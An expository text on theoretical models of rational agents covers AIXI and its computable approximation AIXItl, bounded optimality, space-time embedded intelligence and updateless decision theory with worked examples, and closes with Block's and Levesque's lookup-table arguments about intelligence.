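AIXI does not know the probabilities μ(q). Hutter replaces them with 2^(−ℓ(q)), where q is now a program that computes an environment and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. In cycle k, AIXI's action is

aₖ = argmax_aₖ max_π Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · Vₖ(π, q).

The sum covers every program q that would have responded to the agent's actions so far with the observations it has received. The policies π are those that agree with the agent's past actions and take aₖ next, and Vₖ is the reward from cycle k onwards. A program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight. These weights come from Ray Solomonoff's *universal prior*, which favours simple explanations. The same substitution in the alternating formula gives the same agent.

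Hutter imagines an agent that might receive video images of around 65,000 bits and live for about four billion cycles. It would practically never receive the same image twice, so a table of past inputs and good responses would be of little use. AIXI instead uses its whole history to decide which environments are still possible.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but other agents do better in particular environments. Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other, so any agent receives no reward after its first action in one of the two worlds.

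AIXI's definition is short because it refers to all programs without running any of them. Computing the sum requires knowing which programs eventually produce the right observations. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. We can run more programs for longer and add the weight of each one that gives the right output, but we never know how much weight is still missing.

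Hutter wrote in 2003 that this procedure would eventually settle on AIXI's action, although nobody could tell when it had done so. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) notes that exact AIXI may be harder to compute than this suggests, because successive estimates can keep switching between two equally good actions. Accepting an action that is very slightly worse than the best avoids this problem.

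An incomputable agent can still have a finite lookup table. With two possible observations and a lifetime of ten cycles, AIXI's policy has only 1,023 rows, so there is a program that stores the correct 1,023 actions and runs quickly. For any fixed lifetime, the policy is easy to run once the table is known, and easy to store if the table is small. However, no general procedure correctly fills in these tables for every lifetime.

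AIXI also ignores running time, which makes some hard tasks look easy. Hutter considers an agent that must break RSA encryption by factoring a large number. Trial division is a short program for this, so AIXI needs very little information to learn the task. Hutter deliberately separates how much experience an agent needs from how much computation it needs, which makes his theory so simple.

### Searching through programs within limits

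An obvious remedy is to consider only environments that some program of at most l bits can compute within t steps. Hutter calculates that the resulting agent takes about 2ˡ times as long as a brute-force planner that already knows which of these environments it is in. He finds the comparison uninteresting because a brute-force chess program plays very badly when limited to a reasonable time. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, limits the agent's own candidate policies and leaves the environments unrestricted, although Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it as limiting the hypotheses it considers.

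Each candidate is a program that outputs an action and a rating in every cycle. The rating is an estimate of the future reward the program will collect. AIXItl follows the candidate with the highest rating. It can't use the candidates' true expected rewards instead, because those depend on the universal prior and are as hard to compute as AIXI itself. Ratings are worthless without some check, however, since a program could output random actions and rate each of them at a billion. Hutter therefore admits only programs for which there is a proof that their ratings never exceed their true expected reward. Slightly condensed, the algorithm is as follows:

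1. List all strings of P bits and check which of them are valid proofs that some program never rates itself too highly. Keep those programs.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Allow each remaining program t steps per cycle. If it has not produced an action and a rating by then, stop it and set its rating to 0. Rewards are never negative, so this rating can't be too high.
4. Run all the programs on the history so far, and perform the action of the one with the highest rating.
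5. Add the new observation to the history and go back to step 4.

The programs keep their working memory between cycles, so they don't have to repeat earlier computations. Hutter proves that the rating AIXItl acts on is always at least as high as the rating of any program within the three limits l, t and P. AIXItl itself is a short program. It stores only a fixed set of instructions and the three limits, so its length grows with the logarithms of those limits.

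Its running time is proportional to 2ˡ · t per cycle, after a preparation time proportional to P² · 2ᴾ. If l is 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, there are around 10³⁰ programs to run. At one microsecond each, a single action would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Even Chapman's small circuit for stacking blocks takes about 3,000 bits to write down, and there are more than 10⁹⁰⁰ programs of that length. The preparation usually takes even longer, because a proof about a program tends to be longer than the program.

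The search takes this long partly because it gives every program the same amount of time. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a prediction method that runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program prefix a 2⁻ⁿ share of the computing time. The slowdown then depends on the length of the program one hopes to match, rather than on a limit set in advance, but it still grows exponentially with that length. A 20-bit program runs about a million times more slowly than it would alone, and a 40-bit program about a trillion times more slowly.

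Requiring proofs creates a separate difficulty, because a program may act well even though nobody can prove a useful lower bound on its reward. Even if a program never overrates itself, there may be no proof of this, or the shortest proof may have more than P bits. Such a program could satisfy the condition by always rating itself at 0, but AIXItl would then ignore it whenever another program had a higher rating. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, finding a good action is ever completely separate from justifying it, though he concedes that the justification may not translate into a number. The problem is probably common. For example, DeepStack plays poker well using estimates that may be too high or too low, so it wouldn't pass Hutter's test.

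AIXItl may also switch to a different program in the middle of a task. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game, which is difficult because the new player must continue someone else's plan. Changing players between games doesn't cause this problem.

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) calls AIXItl "completely infeasible to implement in practice" but useful for thinking about practical algorithms. It compares AIXItl to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself once it finds a proof that the change is an improvement.

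A designer can avoid proofs by testing programs directly. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a search that examines a fixed number of proposed replacements for a program. The search limits how long each replacement can take to generate and to run, and accepts one only if it scores higher than the original. These limits ensure that the search always finishes, and the paper proves that no such guarantee is possible without them. But a test of T steps shows only how a program performs during those steps, while Hutter's proofs apply to every possible history.

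### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian define the ideal agent without ratings or proofs. For a machine M and a set E of environments with known probabilities, a *bounded-optimal* program is

p* = argmax_p V(p, M, E),

where p ranges over all programs that M can run. V is the expected utility of what actually happens when M runs p, including anything that goes wrong while the program is still computing. The definition needs no separate penalty for computing time, because the delay has already affected the outcome.

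In one of their examples, an agent can run three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline arrives at a random moment in the first ten seconds, and an agent that has no answer by then gets nothing. The five-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5, so it is worth 0.25. The seven-second procedure gives better answers but finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth only 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the two are worth 0.375 and 0.455, so the best program there runs the slower procedure instead.

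Suppose another program gives the same answers as the five-second procedure but takes nine seconds. It is worth 0.05, a fifth as much. The two programs compute the same function from questions to answers, but they implement different policies, because a policy specifies what the agent does at each moment, including doing nothing while it computes. A lookup table and a formula therefore have the same value if they produce the same actions at the same times, but their values can differ if one is slower.

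An agent could instead try to choose the best amount of thinking for each decision. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this in 1971 as a standard of rationality that accounts for the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian object that working out how long to think also takes time, often more than the original decision. Their definition avoids this regress because it evaluates the complete program, including any part that determines when to stop thinking.

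They also proved that some simple programs are bounded-optimal. In one of their tasks, a machine reads postcodes on letters and has to sort each letter before the next arrives. In a simulation at six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks, starting with fast, less accurate ones, did about 7 percent better than the best single network, without extra hardware.

If the designer doesn't know when the deadline will come, the agent can run the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, and use the best answer it has when time runs out. Russell and Subramanian show that on a machine four times as fast, this sequence does at least as well as the best program for the actual deadlines. Four is a small factor compared with AIXItl's 2ˡ, but the designer must already have the best program for each deadline, whereas AIXItl's factor includes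 the computation needed to search for a program.

Choosing programs can also change what counts as rational in a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. If two players with unlimited computing power play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect every time. But an almost fully cooperative equilibrium exists if both players are finite-state controllers whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, according to a theorem that Russell and Subramanian attribute to Abraham Neyman.

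*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) links Hutter's limits on length and time to bounded optimality. It counts reading observations, choosing computations and storing their results as part of the agent's work. It then defines how much help an agent needs as the length of the shortest extra input that would let it reach a required level of performance within a work budget B. This measure expresses how far stored information can replace computation. Consider an agent that already has the program for trial division and must factor the product of two 1,024-bit primes. With an unlimited budget, it needs no extra input. With a small budget, 1,024 bits are enough, because the input can be one of the primes, and the agent may need nearly that many if no fast method of factoring exists.

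### Agents that the world computes

Bounded optimality still places the machine outside the world, where nothing can damage or reprogram it. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Orseau points out that any real program will be part of the world and computed by it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) builds this into the definition of an agent in two steps.

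In the first version of the model, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power runs it. For any program, there is an environment that always gives that program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1, so no program can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. Two programs that produce the same actions at the same times can also differ in value, because the environment can respond to a program's text as well as its behaviour. Under bounded optimality, only the actions and their timing matter.

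In the second step, the environment also runs the program. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's memory at time t. The best initial program, among those of at most l bits, is the π₁ that maximises V(π₁), where

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · (γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)).

Here ρ gives the probability of the next memory contents under the laws of the world, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The formula needs no time limit because the world determines how much computation the agent gets. Its only maximisation is over π₁, whereas AIXI's alternating formula has one for every cycle. Once the program is running, the laws of the world determine everything it does. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write π₁ make a genuine choice, and add that the programmers are part of the world too.

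They illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The initial program is a small square of cells that contains a pattern called the "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that move across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, perhaps because it detects gliders and avoids them. The limit of l bits applies only at the start, so the agent may later grow or move to other cells.

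In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) take up this model because a self-improving agent may replace its whole architecture, which a model with a fixed architecture can't represent. Wyeth and Hutter agree that it seems to capture all the problems of an agent inside its world, but they think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Their criticism is fair, because the definition determines which initial program is best once someone specifies ρ but doesn't describe how such an agent would learn or plan, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ for our own universe.

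Other researchers keep AIXI's method of learning but try to model the agent as part of the world it learns about. The original AIXI can't do this because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains an AIXI agent. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* objects more generally that AIXI defines rationality only by assuming an agent much larger than its environment.

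Wyeth and Hutter examine a simple repair, *joint AIXI*, which uses one universal prior to predict both its own actions and its observations. They test it on a world where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct observations falls to zero, even though the rule is very simple. These sequences are chosen to make the agent fail, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever produce one itself. Rescaling the predictions so that their probabilities add up to one ensures that the agent eventually learns to predict every deterministic world.

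Wyeth and Hutter consider *reflective AIXI* more promising. It uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. This lets the agent's hypotheses include worlds with other agents of its own kind. An algorithm can approximate a suitable oracle more closely the longer it runs, so reflective AIXI can also be approximated this way. But it still assumes unlimited computation, and they say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program.

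*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with agents that predict their own actions. Each agent's hypotheses are whole "universes" that include the agent itself. The agent again gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run unrelated programs, because the description includes the shared program only once. The agent therefore expects similar agents to behave similarly, and treats its own actions as evidence about what they will do.

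## Decision theories that choose a whole policy

Choosing a complete policy in advance is central to game theory. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern imagine a player who decides before the game what to do in every situation the rules allow, instead of making each decision when it comes up. They call this plan a *strategy*, which is another name for a policy.

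Von Neumann and Morgenstern argue that having to choose a whole strategy in advance doesn't restrict the player. A strategy can make each move depend on everything the player will know when the move is due, so a player who chooses in advance can do anything that one who decides along the way can. The only extra burden is the mental work of preparing for every eventuality, which they consider harmless in a mathematical analysis.

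In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken literally, the first requires people to consider every possible policy for the rest of their lives and pick one now. Savage called this ridiculous, because planning even a picnic or a game of chess this way is far beyond human ability. He kept the principle but applied it only to *small worlds*, simplified problems that leave out most of what could happen.

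In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Using the saucer is a small policy (look at the egg, then add it only if it is good), but Savage's table of outcomes treats it as a single act. Using a small world keeps the list of policies short, but Savage gives no method for deciding what the list can safely omit. He admitted that he had no general rules for choosing a small world and thought it might always take judgement and experience.

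### When others respond to the policy

In Hutter's model, an agent that picks one action at a time behaves exactly like one that picks the best policy, because each observation depends only on what the agent has already done. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case of blackmail in which the two methods lead to different choices.

A researcher can predict an AI system's actions by studying its source code. He can release a computer virus that will cost him and the system at least $150 million each, unless the system pays him $100 million within a day. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay.

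If the system waits until it observes the virus and then picks the best action, it pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus. But if the system's policy is to refuse, he never releases the virus and the system loses nothing. The probability of observing the virus depends on what the system would do if it observed it, which Hutter's formulas don't allow.

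Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that chooses a whole policy can do at least as well as one that waits for its observations, because it can always adopt the policy of doing what seems best after each observation. An agent that waits cannot always follow the best policy. This comparison applies before the agent has observed anything. If the researcher misjudges the system and releases the virus anyway, refusing costs an extra $50 million. But if the loss from the virus is exactly $150 million, refusing is still the better policy as long as he would make this mistake less than two-thirds of the time.

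Philosophers disagree about whether this makes refusing rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises a related theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, who judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the agent fares with it. In one disputed case, an agent can take one or both of two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Agents who leave it usually get a million dollars, while those who take both boxes usually get $1,000. The critic still considers it rational to take both, because the agent gets $1,000 more that way, whatever the boxes already contain.

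The disagreement matters less to someone designing an agent, because a person who writes the program before the blackmailer reads it really is choosing a policy. Soares and Fallenstein point out that *causal decision theory*, which judges an act only by what it causes, also recommends building agents that refuse, although it recommends paying once the virus is out. The two sides disagree about an agent that is already in the situation and could still do otherwise.

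### Two versions of updateless decision theory

David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing policies instead of single acts. Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai describes the world as a program that calls the agent's decision program, possibly in several places. The agent's input is everything it remembers and currently perceives, so it corresponds to the observation history.

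Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives exact definitions of two versions. In both, the agent cares about a list of programs P₁, P₂, …, such as the different worlds it might be in. E stands for one complete way these programs could run, and U(E) is its utility. In UDT 1.0, M(x, y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent gave output y to input x. After receiving x, the agent calculates

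EUₓ(y) = Σ_E M(x, y, E) · U(E)

for every possible output y and returns the one with the highest value.

One of Dai's examples is *counterfactual mugging*. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads and the predictor is always right. Under UDT 1.0, paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth $100. The agent therefore pays, although it can see that the coin has landed heads.

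The theory is called "updateless" because the agent does not set the probability of tails to zero after seeing heads. It uses the observation only to find out which entry of its policy it is choosing. Even with an imperfect predictor, paying has the higher expected value whenever it makes a favourable prediction more than one percentage point more likely.

UDT 1.1 replaces outputs with complete mappings from inputs to outputs. M(f, E) is now the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent implemented the mapping f. The algorithm has three steps:

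1. Calculate EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E) for every mapping f that the agent might implement.
2. Keep the mapping f* with the highest value.
3. Return f*(x) for the input x.

Only the last step uses the input. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers f* needs to do the calculation only once.

### Two numbered copies

Dai introduced UDT 1.1 after he found a simple problem that UDT 1.0 may fail to solve. Someone copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy has to choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each receives $10, and otherwise they receive nothing. There are four mappings:

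| Output for number 1 | Output for number 2 | Payment to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 has to estimate what copy 2 will do if copy 1 chooses A. If it assumes the copies always choose the same option, A and B both seem worth nothing. If it assumes they always choose different options, both seem worth $10. A and B are tied in either case, so if the program resolves ties in favour of A, both copies choose A and receive nothing.

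Under UDT 1.1, the last two mappings in the table are tied for the highest value. But both copies run the same calculation before they look at their numbers, so they break the tie the same way. If they pick the third mapping, each copy looks up its number in it, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. Choosing a mapping always coordinates the copies, because each mapping specifies both choices and its value reflects the combination.

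UDT 1.0 can succeed if it starts with suitable beliefs. Suppose both copies are certain that copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B. Copy 1 then expects $10 from A and nothing from B, and copy 2 expects the reverse, so their beliefs come true. The opposite beliefs would also come true, and the problem gives no reason to start with one set rather than the other, so whoever builds either set into M has already solved the coordination problem for the agent.

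UDT 1.0 can also settle on an inferior policy when there is no tie. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed and can ask for $10 or $20. It receives the money only if it would have asked for the same amount after the other result. An agent that expects to ask for $10 after tails should also ask for $10 after heads, and vice versa. Asking for $10 in both cases is what game theorists call an *equilibrium*, meaning that changing only one of the choices would not improve the outcome. UDT 1.1 compares the complete mappings and asks for $20 in both cases.

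This guarantee assumes that M is accurate and that both copies run the same program. Two agents with different programs may break ties differently. The numbers 1 and 2 and the letters A and B have a familiar order, so two strangers could probably agree on "1 takes A". With unfamiliar symbols, each agent might order them in its own way, and both could make the same choice.

### The cost of comparing mappings

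Two numbers and two options allow only four mappings, but an eight-bit input and a yes-or-no output allow about 10⁷⁷. The program that performs the three steps is short, however large the mapping it selects. The agent could store f* as a table after the first calculation, or save memory by repeating the calculation for every input, but neither is feasible for inputs of any realistic size.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai says that he describes the algorithm as a brute-force search "for simplicity", and that a real agent would need a cleverer way to find the best output. The theory can rank mappings from best to worst without requiring an agent to list them, just as one can define the shortest route between two cities without listing all routes.

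Another of Dai's examples illustrates the difference. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them all, one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states a probability p that the next ball will be red. Each prediction adds log₂ p to its score if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white. There are 671 possible histories of earlier draws that the agent could have seen when it makes a prediction. Even if the agent may state only whole percentages, there are about 10¹³⁴⁵ mappings from histories to predictions.

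The agent can find the best mapping by reasoning instead of searching. A logarithmic score is highest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones, so the agent should always state

p = red balls left / all balls left.

This rule gives 5/10 for the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball. Dai also suggests a cruder method, where the agent generates random mappings, estimates their average scores and keeps the best. This would take far too many attempts, because a random prediction has at most a 20 percent chance of being within 0.1 of the right value, so only about one mapping in 10⁴⁶⁹ would be that close for every history. A method that adjusts one prediction at a time would do far better.

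A comment on Dai's proposal goes further and defines the right action using a hypothetical lookup table. This is the giant table that the agent's creator would write with enough time and computing power, giving the best output for every input. The agent should work out what the entry for its current input would be and return that. Another commenter called this "'pass the buck' decision theory", but the definition describes well what an implementation of UDT 1.1 has to achieve.

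The agent can sometimes work out one row without the others. In the urn example, the formula gives the entry for any history directly. But in the problem with two copies, the row for number 1 could be A or B, depending on which of the two best tables the creator would have written. An agent that computes single rows therefore needs a way to ensure they all come from the same table.

Some worlds allow no clever method for finding the best policy. For example, a world might reward only agents that implement one particular mapping out of the 10⁷⁷ possible mappings for eight-bit inputs. An agent that knows nothing else about this mapping can only try mappings one after another. If it can read the world's program, it may find the winning mapping there, but a typical mapping has no description much shorter than its table. An efficient version of UDT 1.1 therefore has to assume that its world has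 more structure than this.

### Infinitely many mappings

An agent that can't put a limit on how much it will remember has to prepare for inputs of every length. That makes the number of mappings infinite, so UDT 1.1, as McAllister defines it, can't calculate a value for each one. A finite description of the set doesn't solve this problem, because the agent still has to find the mapping with the highest value.

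There may not even be a highest value. Suppose an agent has to name a whole number n and receives a utility of 1 − 1/n. Whatever number it names, a larger one would be better. No mapping is then best, though the theory still ranks any two mappings correctly. An agent that names a million falls only a millionth short of the upper limit of 1.

If later choices matter less and less, the agent can ignore the distant future at little loss. Suppose total utility is between 0 and 1, and everything after step t can change it by at most 2⁻ᵗ. An agent that plans only 20 steps ahead loses less than a millionth of a unit of utility. The number of policies for those 20 steps is finite, though far too large to list.

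The sum over possible worlds causes a more serious difficulty. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) considers an agent whose hypotheses include all computable functions. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined if utility has no upper or lower limit, though it describes one of these assumptions as possibly implausible. A program's probability roughly halves with each additional bit, but the rewards that programs can produce grow much faster, so the terms of the sum don't shrink and the sum doesn't converge.

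UDT 1.1 can't rank policies without expected utilities, whether the policies are tables or short programs. An agent that chooses one action at a time by expected utility has the same problem, so it isn't specific to choosing whole policies. The usual remedy is to bound utility, as Hutter does with rewards.

### Predicting programs

If an agent compares programs instead of tables, the candidates can be much shorter but are harder to evaluate. The agent has to run a program to learn its output, instead of looking it up in a table, and some programs never produce one. The agent can avoid this problem by limiting each program's running time, as AIXItl does, or by considering only finite-state controllers.

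The agent also has to predict how the world would respond to each policy. In Dai's theory, choosing an output affects every part of the world that computes the same function, including parts that use a different program. For example, a predictor might store the agent's policy as a lookup table while the agent computes its actions from a formula. When the agent considers a different policy, it has to suppose that the predictor's table would be different too.

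Soares and Fallenstein treat this as a separate idea from policy selection and give a second blackmail case to show why both are needed. In this case, the researcher obtains the system's original source code before the system can commit to refusing. A version of causal decision theory that chooses whole policies still recommends paying, because it treats the researcher's prediction, which he makes by studying the old code, as unaffected by what the system now decides. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the system has to ask what would follow if its algorithm produced a different output wherever it runs, and they say nobody has a satisfactory formal account of this.

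The agent can't always solve the problem by running all the relevant programs. If the agent decides by running the predictor, and the predictor works by running the agent, neither finishes. The agent therefore needs to estimate the predictor's answer instead of computing it. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition" provides such estimates, and he says how it would work is an open question.

M would also need an enormous amount of information. Suppose the agent takes one of two actions and then receives one of two observations, and does this five times. If the next observation depends only on past actions and observations, 682 probabilities describe the whole world. If it can depend on the agent's entire policy, there are 2³¹ policies, each with 31 histories at which the next observation could differ, so a full description needs about 67 billion probabilities. The agent couldn't learn all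 of these by trial and error, and calling it updateless can obscure how much its designer would have to specify in advance.

### Choosing a policy for later computation

*Logical Induction*, published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A *logical inductor* works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. The probabilities become more reliable with more computing time.

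Using these probabilities in UDT creates a dilemma. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, it gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that has computed the digit and found it even sees no chance of receiving the $10,000, so it refuses to pay. An agent that ignores that result pays, but if it ignored all such results, it would be useless for most other purposes.

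Abram Demski proposed a way out in 2017. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy specifies how to act on the later probabilities. If Pₛ stands for the early probabilities and Pₙ for the later ones, the agent calculates

π* = argmax_π Eₛ[U | the agent follows π]

and performs the action π*(Pₙ), where Eₛ is the expected value according to Pₛ. The results of later computation therefore play the role of observations in a conditional plan.

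In the example with π, the early inductor gives each parity a probability of about one half. A policy of paying if the digit is even is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, so the agent adopts it. Suppose someone also offers the agent a bet in which it wins $1 for naming the parity correctly and loses $1 otherwise. A policy of naming an answer immediately is worth nothing on average, while a policy of naming whatever the later computation finds is worth almost $1. The agent can therefore use the same early calculation to choose a policy that relies on the digit for the bet and still pays the predictor.

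The outcome depends heavily on when the agent makes this early choice. If the inductor runs too long, it has already determined that the digit is even, and the agent refuses to pay. If it stops too soon, it may not have learned that later computations are more reliable than early guesses, and the agent may commit to a foolish policy. The right moment depends on the problem, because one predictor may use a digit that takes a second to compute and another may use one that takes a year.

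By 2019 Demski had come to doubt that policy selection provides the concepts needed for several agents to coordinate. He connected this with the difficulty of reasoning about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out. The game of Chicken illustrates the problem. Each of two drivers can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 3 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both go straight, each loses 10.

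Suppose each agent's early calculation gives a 90 percent probability that the other will swerve. Going straight then seems to be worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 points, and swerving 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Both agents commit to going straight, and they crash. Thinking more about the other agent might have prevented this, but each has a reason to commit early, because an opponent who can predict the commitment does better to swerve. A common rule for resolving ties is not enough here, because the agents prefer different outcomes, whereas the agents in the problem with two copies wanted the same outcome and only had to pick the same mapping.

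### When separate choices are enough

In 2024 a researcher who writes as Diffractor returned to UDT 1.0 and asked in which worlds separate choices lead to the best policy. The simplest such worlds are those in which each choice makes its own contribution to expected utility, whatever the agent does elsewhere:

EU(π) = c + Σ_h g_h(π(h)),

where h ranges over the observation histories, g_h is the contribution of the action chosen after h, and c is a constant. The sum is highest when each of its terms is highest, so the agent can choose each action separately. With 20 histories and two actions, it has to compare only 40 contributions instead of 1,048,576 policies.

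The urn example has this form because a prediction affects neither later draws nor the scores of other predictions. Counterfactual mugging has it too, because the agent has only one choice to make. A problem can therefore include a predictor without requiring UDT 1.1. Choosing each action separately can also be enough when the choices affect one another, as in Hutter's model, where the agent can choose the last action first and work backwards.

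In the problem with two copies, let p be the probability that copy 1 chooses A and q the probability that copy 2 does. The chance that they choose differently is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

Because of the term −2pq, copy 1 should raise p if q is below one half and lower it if q is above. Neither copy can find its best choice without knowing the other's.

Diffractor gives up the guarantee of a global optimum and lets the agent improve its policy in small steps. If expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities in a policy, then the effect of a small enough change is almost the sum of the effects of adjusting each choice separately. The agent can work out which way to adjust each choice, adjust all of them slightly, and repeat.

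The result depends on the starting point. If both copies begin with a probability of 0.5 for A, neither gains by changing its own probability slightly, so they stay there with an expected payment of $5 each. If copy 1 begins at 0.6 and copy 2 at 0.5, copy 2 moves towards B, which gives copy 1 a reason to move towards A, and they end up with $10 each.

In the problem where the agent asks for $10 or $20 after a coin toss, adjusting the policy in small steps can lead to the inferior equilibrium. If p and q are the probabilities of asking for $20 after heads and tails, the expected payment is 20pq + 10(1 − p)(1 − q). Raising p helps only if q is above one third, and raising q helps only if p is above one third. An agent that starts with both at 0.5 learns to ask for $20, while one that starts with both at 0.25 learns to ask for $10. UDT 1.1 always finds the better policy, but it has to compare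 every combination of actions, which the small steps were meant to avoid.

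## Telling a table from a computation by behaviour

A theory that ranks policies by expected utility must rank a lookup table and a program equally if they always take the same actions at the same times. The philosopher Ned Block argued that the two can still differ in intelligence. His example is an imaginary machine that converses as well as a person by looking up every reply. Nobody could build it, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that matters. Similarly, researchers who study AI agents want to know what a system's behaviour reveals about its internal parts.

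### Block's conversation machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Since some judges are easy to fool, *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) considers a stricter standard that doesn't depend on a judge. By this standard, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody makes.

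Block then describes a machine that meets the standard. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. A large team picks out those in which one side's replies are always sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour. In another version, the team stores a tree with one reply to each thing the judge could type at each point, perhaps the reply that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The tree is a lookup table for a deterministic policy, with one entry for each observation history.

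Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and stored it. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also emits intelligent replies that come from someone else, except that the machine's programmers never hear the questions. He doesn't think this is true of every machine that people design, because a program with general methods for learning and solving problems could make a pun its programmers had never thought of.

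Block calls his conclusion *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as searching a list of stored replies, are too simple to make behaviour intelligent. He says it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians are intelligent just because their minds work differently from ours. In his view, the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing.

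Block knew the list would be enormous. He supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. But he said his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, even if the laws of physics rule it out.

### A room for adding numbers

Hector Levesque, who had earlier defined what makes a conditional plan correct, objects to this kind of reply. His main target in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) is a similar thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a large book of instructions to turn Chinese messages into convincing Chinese replies. Critics said that the man and the book together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese.

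Levesque thinks that depends on the book. Since nobody knows what a book for Chinese would contain, he replaces Chinese with arithmetic. A person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person chooses a chapter using the first number, then a section using the second, and continues until they reach an entry containing the sum. Someone who memorised Book A would give correct answers without adding anything.

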